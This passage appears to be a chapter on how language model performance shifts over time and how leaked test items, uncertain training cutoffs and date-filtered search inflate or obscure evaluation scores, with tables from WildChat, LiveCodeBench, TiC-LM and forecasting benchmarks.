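To measure how much the prompts differed in each setting, Seegmiller and Preum relied mainly on MAUVE, a score originally designed to compare machine-written text with human writing. The calculation has four steps:

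1. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. A clustering program groups similar prompts and records what share of each sample falls into each cluster. These shares stand in for p(x) and q(x).
3. The program forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and calculates how far P and Q each diverge from R.
4. Plotting the two divergences against each other on a rescaled axis gives a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

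MAUVE is 1 if the two samples are split among the clusters in the same proportions and close to 0 if they have hardly any clusters in common. It rises with overlap, but a MAUVE of 0.54 does not mean that P and Q share 54% of their probability mass. Like an estimate from a domain classifier, MAUVE also depends on the features, which in LENS come from the language model under test.

| Division | MAUVE | Lost to the reference model | Won | Tied |
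|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The rates add up to slightly less than 100%, probably because some of the judge's verdicts were unusable.)

### What a loss rate measures

The paper's abstract describes large performance drops with a "73% average loss", which is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. The judge did not record how much better the winning answer was, so a model could have lost each of those comparisons by a small margin.

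Even without a shift, a model would also lose some comparisons. Two equally good models that tied as often as the models in the time settings would each lose about 41% of comparisons, so the actual 44% is less than 4 points above what we would expect with no shift. Leaving out ties, the reference model won 54.5% of the comparisons, a narrow margin.

Seegmiller and Preum found that the loss rate tended to rise with lag. A loss rate of 44% from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 points, so one setting alone can't reliably show this trend. The loss rates in the time settings also had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so chance could account for most of the variation, and the effect of lag is probably small.

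### Why the other losses are so much larger

Overlap, as measured by MAUVE, does not predict the order of the three performance drops (across user groups, times and places). Prompts from different user groups overlapped more than prompts from different times, yet models lost twice as often across user groups. Among the place settings, more overlap did go with fewer losses. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, where MAUVE was 0.54. Models tested across times lost only 44%, although their average MAUVE was the same.

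The design explains some of this difference. In the time settings, both models train on prompts from the first bucket onwards. For example, if one model trains on months 0 to 3 and the reference model trains on months 0 to 7, about half of the reference model's prompts come from months 0 to 3, and only about an eighth come from month 7, the test month. In the user-group and place settings, the reference model trains only on prompts from the test group, while the other model trains on none from that group. Comparing time with the other divisions therefore confounds the kind of shift with the amount of relevant training data.

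Repeated templates may also favour the reference model. Many WildChat users repeatedly paste the same long instructions and change only a few words. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a template that appears in 81,196 conversations, and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 scripted accounts from the collection. Seegmiller and Preum noticed templated prompts among the high-volume users. They kept only unique prompts, but this does not remove prompts that share a template and differ by a few words. A reference model trained on hundreds of prompts with one template should answer the next one well, even if it has learned little else about the group. This is an inference, since Seegmiller and Preum did not repeat the comparison without templates.

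Templates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Excluding ties, the reference model won 98% of comparisons between user groups. If it won every templated prompt and half of the others, 96% of the prompts would have to be templated to reach that rate. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), removing near-duplicates cut WildChat by about 47%, from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

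Differences in training data quality can't explain the 98% either. Every group is used for both training and testing, so a group with better data would win on other groups' prompts, but this almost never happens.

The reference model may also be training on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts, which could matter most for places. Both of the typical Pennsylvania prompts printed in the paper ask for scripts about college sport, so a few prolific users may dominate a place's sample. One of the Paris prompts is in French, so the English filter also let through some differences in language. Putting all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set, as *Flipping the Dialogue* did, would show how much of the advantage extends to new people. Until someone does this, the 87% and 88% are weak evidence about how a model would serve a new group of users.

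### How leaked test items imitate a shift

Developers gather much of a language model's training text from the web, where test questions and their answers also appear. This test-item leakage inflates scores on older material. Suppose a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar programming problems, but a fifth of the problems published before its training cutoff were in its training data and it remembers all of their solutions. It then scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52% on older problems and 40% on newer ones. The 12-point fall looks like the effect of a shift, but the model was never better than 40% on unfamiliar problems. (Leakage of particular test items is narrower than the leakage of a whole style of image, as with the drawings in CLIP's training data.)

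Leakage should produce a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff, because a model can't have memorised a problem that did not yet exist. A gradual decline has other causes. The web has had less time to accumulate pages about recent events, so a model is less accurate about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier years. After the cutoff, facts and language keep changing, so they differ more and more from the training data.

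The cutoff date is uncertain. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's real cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one, and only its release date gives a strict upper limit. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that Anthropic distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", so two different cutoff dates for one model may both be correct.

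### Dated programming problems

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems from three contest websites and records their release dates. *USA* (2026) reports that the sixth release of the benchmark had 1,055 problems, dated May 2023 to April 2025. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters did much worse on problems from after August 2023, shortly before the model's release. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its official cutoff. The fall occurred mainly on problems from one website, LeetCode. A general loss of programming skill would presumably have lowered scores on problems from all three websites.

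Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested more carefully for a sudden drop at the cutoff. Because newer problems may be harder, they measured each model's lead over models with 2025 cutoffs and compared that lead just before and just after a given date. GPT-4o's lead fell by 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model's lead fell by a statistically significant amount at any other date they tested. This is strong evidence of leakage, because a change in the problems would not coincide with each model's own cutoff.

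Rewriting benchmark problems can hide a drop in performance on those published after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used another model to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which solutions were correct. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline after their cutoffs. One explanation is that their higher scores on the older problems had depended on wording seen in training. An evaluator who used only the rewritten problems would find no clear decline and might wrongly conclude that none of the originals were in the training data.

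Repairs to real software show a similar effect. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tests whether coding agents can fix crashes in the Linux kernel. The agents' patches seemed more likely to be nearly identical to the developers' fix if that fix predated the model's cutoff. This comparison is less even, though, because about 15% of the later bugs were in parts of the kernel with no earlier bugs in the test, so the earlier and later bugs also differed in kind.

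### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Zhang and Stadie tested whether a decline in performance on newer questions proves leakage. They gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. They scored each forecast by its squared error (the Brier score). Four of the five models did better on the older half of the questions, with a gap of up to 0.061 relative to human crowd forecasts. A check that treats any such decline as leakage would have produced a false positive.

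They also prove that scores alone can't determine the amount of leakage, however many questions an evaluator has. The evaluator also needs to know what the model would have scored on the older questions without leaked information. An evaluator can estimate that score from a second model that has no leaked information, or by assuming that performance without leakage changes smoothly across the cutoff, so that any sudden change there comes from leakage.

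Even a faint memory of leaked text can greatly improve a model's forecast score. If a model without leakage would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.6² = 0.36. If leaked text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.3² = 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, leakage that moves a forecast by a fraction w of the distance to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the Brier score the model would have had without leakage.

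Zhang and Stadie checked their method by deliberately creating leakage. They continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same text, except that invented news documents on 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes only in one copy's training data. Brier scores improved by 0.063 on questions with 64 such documents and did not improve on questions with none. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, the step was 0.052 for the copy with leaked outcomes and 0.012 for the other.

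The step at the cutoff overstated the effect of memorisation, which improved the score by only 0.024 per question on average. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the model also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them. A step can therefore reflect both an inflated score before the cutoff and a depressed score after it.

Among recent models, GPT-5.5 showed a step of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff in a comparison with archived forecasts from related models, but one side of that comparison had only 60 questions. In a comparison with models from other companies, the step was smaller, at 0.034, and not statistically significant. Three other leading models showed no significant step at their own cutoffs, though the test could have missed steps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

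### Training on eleven years of web pages

Researchers can avoid uncertain cutoffs by training the models themselves. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained language models with up to three billion parameters on the first snapshot, then updated them on each later month in turn. Testing every monthly version on every month gives a matrix like the ones for the small Yearbook models.

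They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Because text from some months is harder to predict, they compared each result with that of a reference model trained on all the months. The table converts their results for the three-billion-parameter models into average percentage differences from the reference model's perplexity.

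| Training method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new data, half old | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

(The first three methods used 440 billion tokens, or pieces of words, in total. The reference model used half as many, so negative figures are possible. The second method also lowered the learning rate over time.)

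Training on new data alone made the models forget older pages. Mixing in old data prevented nearly all of this forgetting, and the half-and-half method matched or beat repeated retraining on all three measures, apart from a negligible difference on earlier months, while needing 2.6 times less computing. No method did much to prepare a model for later months, and the choice of method changed results on those months by only about two percentage points.

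The figures for later months average results over lags of up to eleven years, so they don't show how fast a model becomes outdated in its first year. As in the Yearbook matrices, they also give more weight to early versions, which were trained on less text.

Replaying old data helped on some subjects and hurt on others. Training on equal amounts of data from every month lowered perplexity on Stack Exchange answers about mathematics for past, current and later months. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, it raised perplexity for later versions from 19% to 27% above the reference model's. Much of the old data predates PyTorch, so replaying it leaves less training time for relevant pages.

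Leakage may explain some of the advantage on nearby months. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages within each month but not between months, so a page that stays online for a year could appear in the training data for one month and the test data for another. Such copies would presumably become rarer as the gap between training and test months grows, so leakage could produce a gradual decline in performance as well as a sudden drop. This too is an inference, and testing it would require removing from each test month every page that appeared in another month's training data.

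### Date effects in newer models

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of web text and compared its loss on a test year with that of the model trained on that year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it always is in deployment, than when it was older.

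They also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, released in 2026, on questions with known dates. Scores were lower for later years on a task that asks which paper a scientific text cites, but higher for later years on questions about news from 2007 to 2020. All of that news is years older than the model, so the training cutoff can't explain the rise. Without a reference model for each year, these results can't separate changes in the model's knowledge from changes in question difficulty.

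An old score is a poor guide to performance on new material. On LiveCodeBench, predicting a model's score for the next month from a 12-month-old score produced more than twice the error of predicting it from a one-month-old score. Using only the latest month's score reduced the average error by 45% compared with averaging all earlier months.

In medicine, the effect depends on what the test covers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models performed worse on more recent clinical guidelines, with a roughly linear decline and no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The paper suggests this is because older guidelines appear more often in the training text. In contrast, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in performance on newer exams, perhaps because exams mostly cover established knowledge.

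In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after the cutoff than on the full collection. The largest fall was about 4%. Because the full collection includes the later cases, the difference between earlier and later cases must be larger. The paper attributes the falls to both leakage and outdated knowledge, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

Questions about current events depend more directly on recent facts. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from each day's news. The accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell gradually on questions from the months before their training cutoffs, and faster on questions from soon afterwards. Accuracy still fell over time when models could retrieve news articles published up to a fixed date, so access to some newer text did not remove the effect.

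### What search tools change

Search can supply facts that a model's training data lack. In the census example, adding education to the inputs turned a concept shift into a covariate shift. Adding a current news article to the prompt has much the same effect for the question "Who is the president?", because the model can then take the answer from the article instead of relying on its training data.

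In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), research tools improved forecasts for all 12 models, and GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44% to 58%. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, for example when models gave too much weight to rumours.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four search services returned for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They began in September 2026 and collected results every two days while the outcomes were still unknown. Later they gave the saved results to models released before the collection began. These are the Brier scores for the 144 questions with known outcomes, at the last collection before each event:

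| Forecaster | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. None of the four models beat 0.25 without search results, but all four did with them. The improvement was statistically significant only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini, and all four models still scored worse than the market.

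Search also creates a new route for leakage. An evaluator who tests a model on past events can limit the search to pages dated before the outcome. But websites update old pages without changing their dates, so a preview of a match may now contain the final score. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using date filters. The results from one service, Exa, practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with those results, compared with 0.224 with results from another service, Tavily, that were saved before the events. A test with filtered search would have made the model look far better than the market.

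The same problem can affect questions that aren't about the future. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents whose searches find pages about the benchmark itself, some of which contain the answers. A model with a search tool can therefore find leaked answers to questions written after its training cutoff. Limiting the model to search results saved before the answers appeared prevents this. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) similarly builds its questions from monthly news snapshots, which later edits can't change.

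Tao and colleagues also examined why models did worse than the market. They showed Gemini the outcomes and had it label the cases with the largest gaps. Its labels attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model had not received as to information it had misread. In one case, every search service returned forecasts that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market put the probability of the album passing 50,000 close to 100%, and the album sold 61,000.

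Changing the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027 on the same evidence. Most of the variation between services came from one weak service, Serper. A developer whose forecasts get worse after the training cutoff may therefore gain more from better search than from a newer model.
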